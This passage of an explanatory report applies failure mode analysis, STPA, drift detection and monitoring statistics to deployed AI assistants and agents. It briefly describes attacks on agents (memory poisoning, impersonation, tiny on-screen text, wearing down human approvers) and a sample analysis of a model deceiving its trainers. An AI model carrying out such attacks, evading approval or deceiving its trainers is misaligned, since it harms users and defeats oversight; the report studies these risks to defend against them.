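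| Report on orders | Gives a plausible but wrong delivery date, because the order tool returns old data | Customers wait in on the wrong day | Weekly sample, but reviewers see only the conversation | 4 | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| Hand difficult cases to a human | Hands over too few, because the provider changed the model version | Customers get stuck | Daily count of handovers | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| Keep customers' data private | Filter passes every reply, because it lost its connection | A leak would go through | None | 9 | 2 | 10 | 180 |
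| Respond safely to hazards | Gives bad advice about a smell of gas, because the model answers instead of handing over | Possible death or injury | Keyword rule that catches many such messages | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The order tool scores badly on detectability because its wrong dates look like correct ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, notice such faults. The agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where the tool had worked. A team that scores the assistant's tools should therefore consider what the model would see in the conversation when each fault occurs, since the seriousness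 of a fault does not indicate whether the model will notice it.

### What multiplication hides

The RPN ranks the dead filter first, which seems right. But it ranks the expired discount, which costs the company a little money, above the bad advice about gas, which could kill someone. The gas advice scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, the same as the outdated return page at 4 × 5 × 5. Twelve combinations of scores give 100, and their severities range from 1 to 10.

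Multiplying the scores doesn't make sense because they only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and a death is surely more than twice as bad as a stuck customer. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, describes its scores as "expert-assigned ordinal quantities" and not measured risks. Multiplying would make sense with real quantities. If a failure happened 40 times a week, the checks missed half of the cases, and each missed case cost $10, the expected loss would be 40 × 0.5 × 10 = $200 a week.

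The car industry has known for years that two faults can have the same risk priority number (RPN), the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores, even when one is far more serious. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (2020) compares a fault scoring 10 × 8 × 3 with one scoring 3 × 8 × 10. Both come to 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. In older practice, teams had to give attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008), a manual from the American car industry's standards group, suggested that teams should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk.

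In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with an "action priority". The team looks up its three scores, which are still judgements, in a table that returns high, medium or low. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must find a way to reduce a high-priority risk and should do so for a medium one. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detectability, so it is designed to separate pairs like the gas advice and the return page. This brings FMEA closer to reliability-centered maintenance, which also puts consequences first.

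SAE International (2021) introduced action priority in its own FMEA standard, J1739, and added a supplementary analysis for "monitoring and system response". This analysis covers faults that arise while the customer is using the product, and whether the product can detect them and limit the harm, which are the main concerns for a deployed AI system.

### Trying FMEA on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer covered two methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in an order that varied between interviews. She spent about five minutes introducing each method and about ten discussing it, and used a car tyre as the example for FMEA.

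The interviewees, whose existing assessments varied from project to project, liked the structure. A few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. The interviewees were less sure that their employers would adopt it, because product teams get credit for launches, which a risk assessment can delay. One product manager called the two methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and the study did not test whether FMEA finds failures that other methods miss.

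In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and several colleagues then applied both methods to text-to-image systems at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its filters in a product, and using the product to make a film storyboard. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. Using FMEA, they identified 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, respectively. Each FMEA took the lead author 10 to 12 hours after the information had been gathered.

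Some of the failures were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove recently coined English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, and the image generator might then misinterpret their prompts. The researchers compared their results with published problems, but they had no record of later failures to test their predictions against. In their sample entries for the product's prompt filter, the "existing check" for every failure, including a complete failure to block inappropriate prompts, is that the product team monitors user feedback. This check is weak because people who wanted an inappropriate picture are unlikely to complain when they get one.

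Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA to sort the alerts from a system that was already running. They ran an early-stage agent for an auditing task 220 times on synthetic documents, some of which contained planted errors. Fixed rules assigned each alert a severity level. The rules sent 243 alerts to a human and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number people had to review by a factor of 43.

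That saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the difference. Sorting alerts by severity does not help with a failure that raises no distinctive alert. Several of the researchers work for a company called Reins AI, and the paper reports no data from a system in real use.

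### Can the list be complete?

Every part of an aircraft engine was designed to perform a function, so an analyst can go through the parts one by one, but a language model has no such parts list. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that functions in larger models are hard to assess because "the boundaries are not there anymore". Interviewees also asked how the methods could work for a system with many possible applications or no defined one.

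Published lists of failure modes, including several from Microsoft, are a partial substitute. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) divides failures into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintentional ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) counts 11 intentional failure modes in that list.

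In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of 27 failure modes for AI agents. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe the work as an FMEA in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They tested existing systems, reviewed code and designs, and interviewed outside developers. They considered 10 of the modes unique to agents, including "agent impersonation", in which a malicious agent passes itself off as a trusted one. The other 17 include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's memory. For each mode they describe the effects, say where it is likely to arise and give an example, but they don't score or rank the modes, so a company would have to do that itself.

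Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories to the 2025 list after a year of attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some of the original predictions and disproved others. One new category covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, which an attacker can mislead with text too small for a person to read. The 2025 list had no dedicated category for such agents, which had since moved from research into products. An AI product can gain a new function, and new ways to fail, whenever somebody connects another tool, whereas an aircraft engine's functions change when engineers redesign it.

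A company can also build a list from its own records. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents software that reads a particular system's logs and drafts a list of failure modes. It groups them by whether the remedy is to repair the software around the agents, change an agent's role, or supply missing knowledge. The researchers avoid saying that they "infer" the list, because they do not think there is one true list. A list drawn from logs contains only failures that have already happened.

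The classic way to estimate how much such a list leaves out is the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of failure modes seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. Suppose the appliance company's staff have read 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, and ten failure modes appeared in only one conversation each. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains an unlisted failure mode is 10 / 5,000, or 0.2 per cent. At 10,000 conversations a week, that means about 20 such conversations in the coming week.

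Testers tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop when they like the answer, which makes its usual margin of error unreliable. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure mode that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than a simple Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

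This is the best answer so far to the complaint that nobody can list every failure, because a tester can now put an upper limit on the chance of meeting an unlisted one. The limit does not measure how bad that failure would be, and an unlisted failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could still injure somebody. The limit also applies to a fixed mix of tasks. In Li and colleagues' model, the chance of meeting an unlisted failure can only fall as testing continues, but in service it can rise when customers start asking about something new. A deployer would therefore have to work out the limit again using recent conversations.

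### Scores without failure data

An airline can base its occurrence scores on millions of flying hours, but analysts of AI often have no comparable data. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with some social and ethical risks "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample analysis of a model that has learned to deceive the people who train it. The analysis rates the severity of this failure as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and its chance of detection as extremely low. These ratings may be reasonable, but "low but non-zero" could mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion, and the case for spending money on the risk depends on which it is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its severity ratings for agent failures, which it calls illustrative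 assessments, not validated risk scores.

In a year of attacks by Microsoft's testers, the failure they exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, for instance by wearing reviewers down with requests until they approved without looking. This gives some evidence on frequency, but only on how often skilled attackers succeed. How often the failure happens in ordinary use also depends on how many people try.

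A company with a model in service can measure how often common failures occur, whereas a designer with no service records has to estimate. If one conversation in 50 contains a particular error, the appliance company's weekly sample of 200 will contain about four cases. If the rate is one in 50,000, the error will reach a customer about every five weeks but appear in the sample only about once in five years. The company can therefore measure occurrence for the outdated page and the expired discount, but it has to guess for the gas advice. Severe failures are usually rare, which is another reason to rank by severity first.

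AI-FMEA, proposed by Pan and colleagues, relies less on scores. It links each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals an operator could observe and the controls that could limit the damage. It also includes organisational failures, such as weak control over changes and unclear rules for reporting problems upwards, because these affect whether anybody deals with the technical failures. An operator can use the resulting table to decide what to watch without deciding whether an occurrence score should be 3 or 4.

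### Harm when nothing has broken

FMEA starts from the failure of a part or a step. Nancy Leveson, who developed a rival approach to accidents in the early 2000s, argues that safety differs from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but safety depends on how all the parts, the people and their surroundings interact, so an accident can happen while every part works as designed.

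*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. The user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, emails the colleagues about the change, and mentions the appointment. Each tool works as intended, so the harm would not appear in a table of tool failures. An analyst could add a row for "email contains private information", but only after thinking of the problem.

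STPA, which Leveson developed with John Thomas, starts from the harm and works back through the decisions that control the system. The appliance company could apply its four steps to the handover of conversations to staff.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is a customer who keeps using a dangerous appliance.
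2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. A manager sets the staff rota and the handover rules, the assistant decides which conversations to hand over, and staff advise the customer.
3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. The assistant might fail to hand over a customer whose tumble dryer smells of burning. It might hand the customer over when nobody is on duty, or only after ten minutes of troubleshooting, or it might close the conversation before anyone has replied.
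4. They look for reasons why each of these could happen, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the situation.

Suppose the customer writes at 11 p.m. The assistant correctly recognises that the case needs a human and hands it over. The queue accepts it, and the staff arrive at nine the next morning, as scheduled. Nothing has failed, but the customer has waited ten hours with a dangerous dryer. The analysts would find the gap at the fourth step, because in their diagram the assistant receives no signal showing whether anyone is on duty. The remedy is to add that signal and have the assistant tell the customer at once to switch the dryer off.

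*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and an image generator. The sepsis model could pass an audit of its accuracy and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusted it too much or misread its alerts. A hospital could also change the model's place in the STPA diagram by changing its policy, without altering the model. If doctors may ignore the alerts, they are in control, but if they must follow the alerts, the software in effect controls them.

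The researchers also had to add a kind of cause that STPA analysts do not usually consider. Retraining, updates and wider use can change what an AI system does faster than its safeguards keep up. An analysis made at launch therefore goes out of date, and somebody has to redo at least part of it after a major change.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems FMEA misses. In the 2023 image-generator study, both methods identified badly set filters, but STPA also identified the risk that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. However, the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. Nobody has shown that either method prevented a failure in a deployed AI system.

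STPA's main drawback is the work it takes. In the 2023 study, the lead author spent no longer on STPA than on FMEA, not counting the time spent learning how the system worked. In the 2024 study, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to analyze the insulin controller, and the three cases together needed nine control diagrams. Analysts can also disagree about where to draw the boundary or whose losses count, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis separately and compare results. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company with 40 scenarios and money to fix ten still has to rank them some other way.

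Language models might do some of the work, though a safety analysis drafted by AI needs its own checks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help engineers with the third and fourth steps and to organise the many documents an analysis produces. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the cost of STPA, not its value, limits its use. It also reports an STPA analysis of an AI tool of this kind, which found that the tool could email a report before anybody had resolved its validation errors, or attribute two results to different model versions without anyone noticing.

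### Analysing the deployment instead of the model

Many of these objections are much weaker when the analysis covers one use of a model. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model might do, but the appliance company can list the functions it chose for its assistant. Similarly, when Rismani and colleagues analysed the image generator, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. When they narrowed it to making and sharing a storyboard, they could identify the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish as points of control.

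Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to secure because their developers can state precisely what the agent must and must not do. For the calendar agent, they used a version of STPA to derive two rules. An email must not contain details its recipient isn't allowed to see, and after every change to an event the agent must email each attendee once. Software outside the model would check each tool call against these rules before allowing it. The researchers tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none with them.

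Rules of this kind should still work when the model version changes, because they do not depend on how the model reasons. But they need correct labels, and a private appointment that somebody has marked as public would still leak. So far the researchers have checked only a design, not a working product. The approach also suits actions better than advice, because software can block an email to the wrong person fairly easily, but a rule that separates good advice about a burning smell from bad is much harder to write.

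Customers also don't know where the boundary of the analysis is, so somebody will ask the shopping assistant about a medical problem or a dispute with a landlord, and the underlying model will probably answer. The company therefore needs another row in its table for the assistant straying from its subject, with a severity score that reflects the worst thing a customer might ask. FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so the team has to check separately whether one fault could disable several safeguards together. If the company later lets the assistant issue refunds, it will have to review the table again before launch, because wrong answers about returns will then affect payments.

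## Can a decline be detected before it does harm?

Once a team has listed the ways a system can fail, it has to decide which are worth watching for. Airlines prefer inspection to other preventive maintenance wherever it works, because mechanics remove only the units that show signs of trouble and leave the rest in service. But some failures give no warning, so inspection can't prevent them.

### Three conditions for a useful inspection

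Nowlan and Heap set three conditions. Mechanics must be able to detect reduced resistance to a specific failure mode. They must also be able to define a potential failure that an explicit task can find. The time between the potential failure and the functional failure must be reasonably consistent. Engineers call this time the P-F interval; a plainer name is the warning interval.

Metal fatigue is an example of a decline that can be detected before it does harm. A part's resistance to fatigue falls steadily from the time it is new, but at first the decline isn't visible. Once a crack appears, resistance falls faster. Engineers measure how quickly such cracks grow, then choose a crack length at which mechanics must remove the part, well before it breaks.

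The warning interval determines how often mechanics need to look. Suppose a crack becomes visible 500 flying hours before the part breaks. With inspections every 600 hours, a crack could appear and break the part between two of them. With inspections every 200 hours, even if a crack appeared just after one inspection, mechanics would find it at the next, with 300 hours left before the part broke. If they miss one crack in ten at each inspection, they would miss only about one in 100 at both that inspection and the one 200 hours later. The time between inspections plus the time needed to act must be shorter than the warning interval. Consistency matters because if the interval varied between 50 and 2,000 hours, mechanics would have to inspect more often than every 50 hours, and they would nearly always find nothing.

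Inspections can also become more frequent as damage grows. On the Boeing 747's JT9D engine, mechanics first examined certain guide vanes at 600 hours through a borescope, a viewing tube. They looked again after 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours, depending on how far the hot gas had burned through the metal. The 30-hour limit applied only once, to get the aircraft home. Nobody knows the warning intervals for new equipment yet, so airlines start with short inspection intervals and extend them if the first units show no deterioration.

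Some damage follows no such pattern. Mechanics walk around an aircraft looking for leaks and accidental damage, which can occur at any time, whatever the part's condition. Nowlan and Heap note that these inspections have no potential failure to look for and no predictable warning interval. Airlines do the checks anyway because they cost little.

### Which AI failures give warning?

The appliance company's assistant answers warranty questions less accurately than other questions, so its overall accuracy falls as their share rises from 10 to 30 per cent over a year. If the share rises steadily, by about 1.7 percentage points a month, accuracy drops below the company's 95 per cent standard after four months, when warranty questions pass one in six. If staff treat a share of 15 per cent as the potential failure, it occurs after three months, and they have a month to improve the warranty documents.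 A weekly count of question types gives them about four chances during that month to notice that the share has reached 15 per cent.

This case meets all three conditions, with one adjustment. The model's resistance has not changed, so the staff detect the stress approaching its limit. The month of warning depends on the rise staying gradual, and a product recall could push warranty questions past one in six within a day.

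Staff can't detect a new return policy in advance from customers' questions, because those questions stay the same. The only warning is on the company's own calendar, since a manager approved the policy weeks earlier. A similar problem arises when a provider replaces the model version. These failures call for a check after the event, like a mechanic's inspection after an aircraft makes a hard landing, and routine monitoring would not make that check possible any sooner.

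A consistent warning interval is the hardest condition to meet. Vela et al. and Ma et al. studied frozen models, some of which deteriorated abruptly while others got worse and then recovered. Nobody seems to have measured warning intervals across many deployed models, as airlines did for many kinds of parts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists how often to monitor among the questions that are still open.

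### Comparing recent inputs with earlier ones

Most drift detectors compare recent inputs with a reference, such as the training data or inputs from a month when the system worked well. They don't require correct answers, so they take little effort to run.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the best known. For any value *x*, let F₁(x) be the share of reference cases at or below *x*, and F₂(x) the same share among recent cases. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

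D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 30 per cent of last year's orders were under $50, 42 per cent of this month's are, and the gap is no wider at any other price, D is 0.12. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that wide if both samples came from the same population. With *n* cases in each sample, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That threshold is 0.136 for samples of 200 and 0.019 for samples of 10,000, so a gap of 0.12 is not significant in the smaller samples but is about six times the threshold in the larger ones.

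The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check credit scores, ignores sample size. Analysts sort the cases into groups, and the index adds up a term for each group, where *p* is its reference share and *q* its recent share:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

As a rule of thumb, analysts take a value below 0.1 to mean no important change and a value above 0.25 to mean a major one.

Neither formula includes the model's accuracy, which is a serious weakness. Suppose an assistant gets 40 per cent of one type of request right and 90 per cent of everything else, and the difficult type rises from 10 to 20 per cent of traffic.

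- Accuracy before: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85 per cent
- Accuracy after: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80 per cent
- PSI: 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

The index stays below the usual alarm level even though wrong answers have risen by a third. At 10,000 conversations a week, that is 500 more wrong answers. A significance test on that many conversations would flag the change at once, but it would also flag a rise from 10 to 11 per cent, which lowers accuracy by only half a point.

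The population stability index (PSI) can also rise sharply when accuracy has not changed. Suppose delivery questions grow from 20 to 50 per cent of traffic before Christmas and displace other easy questions, while the difficult type stays at 10 per cent. The PSI jumps to 0.44, which is usually treated as a major change, but accuracy stays at 85 per cent.

In both cases the company would do better to multiply each type's current share by the model's known accuracy on that type, then track the sum. This requires a labelled sample of each type, and it works only while the accuracy within each type stays steady.

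### Drift without harm in real data

A model's predictions can shift by a statistically significant amount without becoming less accurate. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022), Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues at IBM monitored three models that forecast how many of each product a shop would sell. In March 2022 they compared the models' inputs and predictions with those from training. On one dataset, the predictions for 20 March were at a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.065 from the training predictions. With about 332,000 cases in each sample, any distance above 0.0033 was significant, but the forecasts were as accurate as before.

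The researchers hoped to find out whether drift could predict a rise in forecast errors. All the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests they report were highly significant, but none mattered in practice, because errors stayed stable for the few weeks they had data. The study therefore shows that these tests can raise false alarms, but not whether a real decline would have come with a warning.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, using both drift caused by the new disease and drift they created artificially. They found that measuring a model's performance did not reliably reveal changes in its inputs. How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from.

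Some researchers have concluded that hospitals should monitor a model's inputs as well as its performance. The best reason is probably that performance figures cover only what somebody thought to measure. A model trained before 2020 has no category for COVID-19, so its scores on the old categories could stay the same while it failed to identify the new disease. A maintenance engineer might still object that drift is not a failure if performance is intact. Drift is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not yet to repair anything.

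### Following a measure week by week

A comparison of two periods can miss a small, lasting change. To catch such changes, factory quality engineers use control charts that combine evidence from many periods.

Suppose the appliance company's staff check 200 random conversations a week and find eight wrong answers on average. This count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off only when staff find more than 16 wrong answers. If the true average rises to 12, accuracy has fallen to 94 per cent, below the company's standard, but the alarm will still not go off in most weeks.

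A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the excess over a level halfway between the good and bad averages, here 10, and never lets the total fall below zero. If *x* is this week's count and *S* the running total, then:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + x − 10)

Suppose the company keeps a running total of each week's wrong answers above 10, and sets the alarm to go off when that total exceeds 12. If the six weeks after the change bring 12, 11, 14, 13, 12 and 13 wrong answers, the total goes 2, 3, 7, 10, 12, 15. The alarm goes off in the sixth week, although no single week's count looked alarming.

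An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent weeks more weight than earlier ones. With a weight of 0.2, each new average is 0.2 × this week's count + 0.8 × last week's average. This average varies a third as much as the weekly counts do, so the company can set its alarm at 10.8 instead of 16. With the same six counts and a starting average of 8, the alarm would go off in the fifth week.

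Detecting such a small change in six weeks is quick, but by then customers have received about 1,200 more wrong answers than usual. Engineers would call this a functional failure, because accuracy was already below standard when the chart showed the decline. To get a warning, the company has to chart something that changes earlier, such as the share of warranty questions. This measure is also far less noisy, because the company can count it in all 10,000 conversations instead of 200.

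### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Many predictive models attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are well calibrated, their average estimates the model's accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. If the model in the worked example were 40 per cent confident on the difficult requests and 90 per cent confident on the others, its average confidence would fall from 85 per cent before the change to 80 per cent after it, revealing the decline that the PSI missed.

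Detecting a decline from a model's confidence depends on the model staying calibrated, and in the hospital studies calibration often drifted. The method also fails completely when the correct answers change, because the model stays as confident as before, as Elbadry and colleagues found with outdated facts.

A model's accuracy cannot be determined from its inputs alone, whatever statistic is used. Customers may ask the same questions before and after a return policy changes, so nobody can tell from the questions which answers are right. Every estimate of accuracy without labels depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and someone has to test that assumption with labels from time to time.

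### Do the alarms pick out the right moments?

Researchers in Delft and Hanover tested label-free detectors on maintenance models that predict which disks or computing jobs in a data centre will fail. Labelling takes a lot of work here because engineers may have to find the cause of a failure before they can record it.

In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) used a year of data on hard disks from the storage company Backblaze and 29 days of data on computing jobs from Google. They trained a model on one period, tested it on the next, and labelled the second period as having harmful drift if its error rate differed significantly from the first's. Then they checked whether a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs flagged the same periods. Their method, McUDI, applies the test only to inputs that matter more than average to the model's predictions.

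| Data | Detector | Harmful periods it flagged | Harmless periods it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Test on all inputs | 72% | 9% |
| Disks | McUDI | 69% | 44% |
| Jobs | Test on all inputs | 90% | 0% |
| Jobs | McUDI | 82% | 1% |

A detector that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent on harmful periods and 0 per cent on harmless ones, an average of 50. Only McUDI on the disk data did better, with an average of 57. The ordinary test caught many of the harmful periods because it raised an alarm almost every time.

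The researchers also simulated a model in service that operators retrained at each alarm. On the disk data, the ordinary test raised an alarm in all 25 periods, which amounted to retraining on a fixed schedule. McUDI raised alarms in an average of 23.4 periods and saved about 6 per cent of the labels. Retraining also made little difference to performance. A disk model that was never retrained had an AUROC (the measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk) of 0.90, against 0.91 for one retrained every time.

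A follow-up by Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025), *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, added two months of Alibaba data on computing jobs. The table gives each model's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of periods in which the detector signalled a need for retraining.

| When operators retrain | Backblaze disks | Google jobs | Alibaba jobs |
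|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Alarm from all inputs | 0.96 (100%) | 0.83 (86%) | 0.58 (0%) |
| Alarm from the important inputs | 0.95 (78%) | 0.81 (89%) | 0.61 (35%) |
| Alarm from condensed inputs | 0.96 (95%) | 0.83 (95%) | 0.60 (25%) |
| Every period | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

One statistical test, at a fixed significance level, indicated retraining every time on one dataset and never on another. No detector was best on all three datasets. Counting how many inputs had changed, as industry guides recommend, did not help distinguish harmful periods from harmless ones. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues advise operators to try several detectors on their own system before relying on one. They also found that a detector's score on short batches of data did not predict its behavior in a longer simulated deployment.

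The results are encouraging for Alibaba, where two detectors came close to the accuracy of constant retraining with a third of the effort or less. But even there, the best model ranked failing jobs only a little better than chance.

Both studies also count an alarm as correct if it comes in the same period as the higher error rate. Such an alarm is useful because it comes before the labels would arrive, but the model is already making more mistakes by then. To show that drift gives warning, researchers would have to measure the warning interval, which is the time from the alarm to the rise in errors, and check whether it was similar from one decline to the next.

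### Language models and agents

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs values that can be put in order, and text has no natural order. Operators of language models therefore usually convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compare the embeddings from different periods. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel of practitioners, includes semantic drift and embedding drift among the problems that can cause significant errors in agents, and the panel also discussed the need for continuous evaluation. Like the simpler detectors, embeddings track changes in the inputs, not whether the model's answers are still correct. They could shift a long way if users started adding more emojis, but they would not register a change of return policy that made the model's answers wrong.

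Fixed test prompts are questions with known answers that staff write once and put to the assistant every night. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in the score beyond the usual random variation means that something in the system has changed, such as the provider's model version, or that something has broken, such as a search tool. This is the best check for sudden faults, and it can find one before the first customer arrives in the morning. It doesn't detect changes in what customers ask. Staff also need to keep the answer key up to date. If the return period changes from 30 days and nobody corrects the key, an assistant that still quotes 30 days will pass.

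To judge large numbers of real conversations, many operators use a second language model as a grader, often giving it the relevant company documents. A grader can read all 10,000 conversations in a week, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, it flags 13.5 per cent of all answers (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10), and about 70 per cent of those flags are false. If 10 per cent are wrong, it flags 17 per cent, and just over half of the flags are false. Doubling the error rate therefore raises the share of flagged answers by only about a quarter.

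Staff can correct for this if they know the grader's two rates:

true error rate = (share flagged − 10) / (80 − 10), with all rates in per cent

This correction turns 13.5 per cent back into 5 and 17 per cent back into 10. But the grader is a deployed model too. If its provider updates it and it starts flagging 13 per cent of right answers instead of 10, the corrected error rate will rise from 5 to about 9 per cent even though the assistant hasn't changed. A company that relies on a grader therefore has to keep checking it against human judgements, and should freeze its version if the provider allows that.

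Agents are harder to monitor because a fault at one step may show up several steps later, or only in the final result. A detector also needs a stable normal state for comparison, and an early-stage agent like the one Boston and colleagues monitored doesn't have one. The agent's tools are often easier to monitor. For example, if the order tool attaches a timestamp to each delivery date, a simple rule can flag data more than a day old.

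### When the correct answers arrive late

The measures that bear most directly on harm need ground truth, which often comes late. IBM's sales models forecast the average for the next seven days, so Eck and colleagues could score each forecast only a week after it was made. Data scientists replace those models every month, so about a quarter of a model's time in use passes before its first forecast can be scored. A lender may have to wait a year or more to learn who repays. The appliance company may never learn that its assistant misinformed a customer who gave up.

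This delay uses up part of the warning interval. The time between checks, the wait for labels and the time needed to act must together be shorter than the interval. If labels take 90 days, an accuracy chart that the lender updates every morning still describes the model as it was three months ago, so more frequent checks would not help.

The labels that arrive first are also unrepresentative. Three months after a lender issues a batch of loans, the only known defaults are the quickest ones. If the lender counts everyone else as a good borrower, its newest loans will look safest. It can avoid this error by comparing loans at the same age, for example by checking whether this spring's borrowers missed more payments in their first three months than last spring's did. An increase can serve as a potential failure if early missed payments have predicted defaults in the past.

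### When acting on a prediction hides the result

Sometimes a prediction never gets a label because somebody acted on it. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 disks, 100 of which are about to fail. A model flags 100 disks, including 80 of those about to fail, and the operators replace every flagged disk. The only disks that then fail are the 20 the model missed.

The service record now shows 100 warnings, none followed by a failure, and 20 failures with no warning. Anyone who scored the model from this record would conclude that it had never been right, even though it caught four out of five failures. Retraining on the record would be worse, because the new model would learn that disks with those warning signs do not fail.

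Lenders have a similar problem, since they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. A borrower who is charged a higher interest rate because a model predicts default will find it harder to keep up the payments.

Maintenance engineers recognised this difficulty decades ago. Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* draws on Howard Resnikoff's mathematical companion to Nowlan and Heap's report for the point that a more effective maintenance programme leaves less information about failures. Critical failures are rare, and after one occurs the owner usually redesigns or replaces the item, so the data never build up. A company that waits for enough failures to analyse must first suffer the failures it wants to prevent. Nowlan and Heap write that where failure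 threatens safety, the whole aim is to have no failures from which anyone could calculate a rate.

The consultant Daryl Mather reports in the article that most companies he has seen begin such programmes with about 30 per cent hard data and 70 per cent knowledge and experience. Much of that knowledge comes from the people who run the equipment every day. At the appliance company, the equivalent people would be the staff who take over difficult conversations. They may notice a new kind of mistake weeks before it shows up on any chart.

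Engineers can get evidence from a failure they prevented. When a mechanic removes a cracked part, a laboratory can measure how much life the part had left. A lender has no comparable way to test whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Language models are often closer to the mechanic's case. If a filter blocks a reply because it seems to contain another customer's address, a person can read the reply in the log and see whether the filter was right. The lack of evidence is therefore worst for models that predict future events, and much milder for models whose output a person can judge by reading it.

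### Random audits and held-out cases

The most dependable remedy is to check some cases at random. Complaints and alarms lead staff only to the failures that customers notice or detectors flag. A random sample can also include the failures they miss, and it provides labels for checking a grader or the confidence scores.

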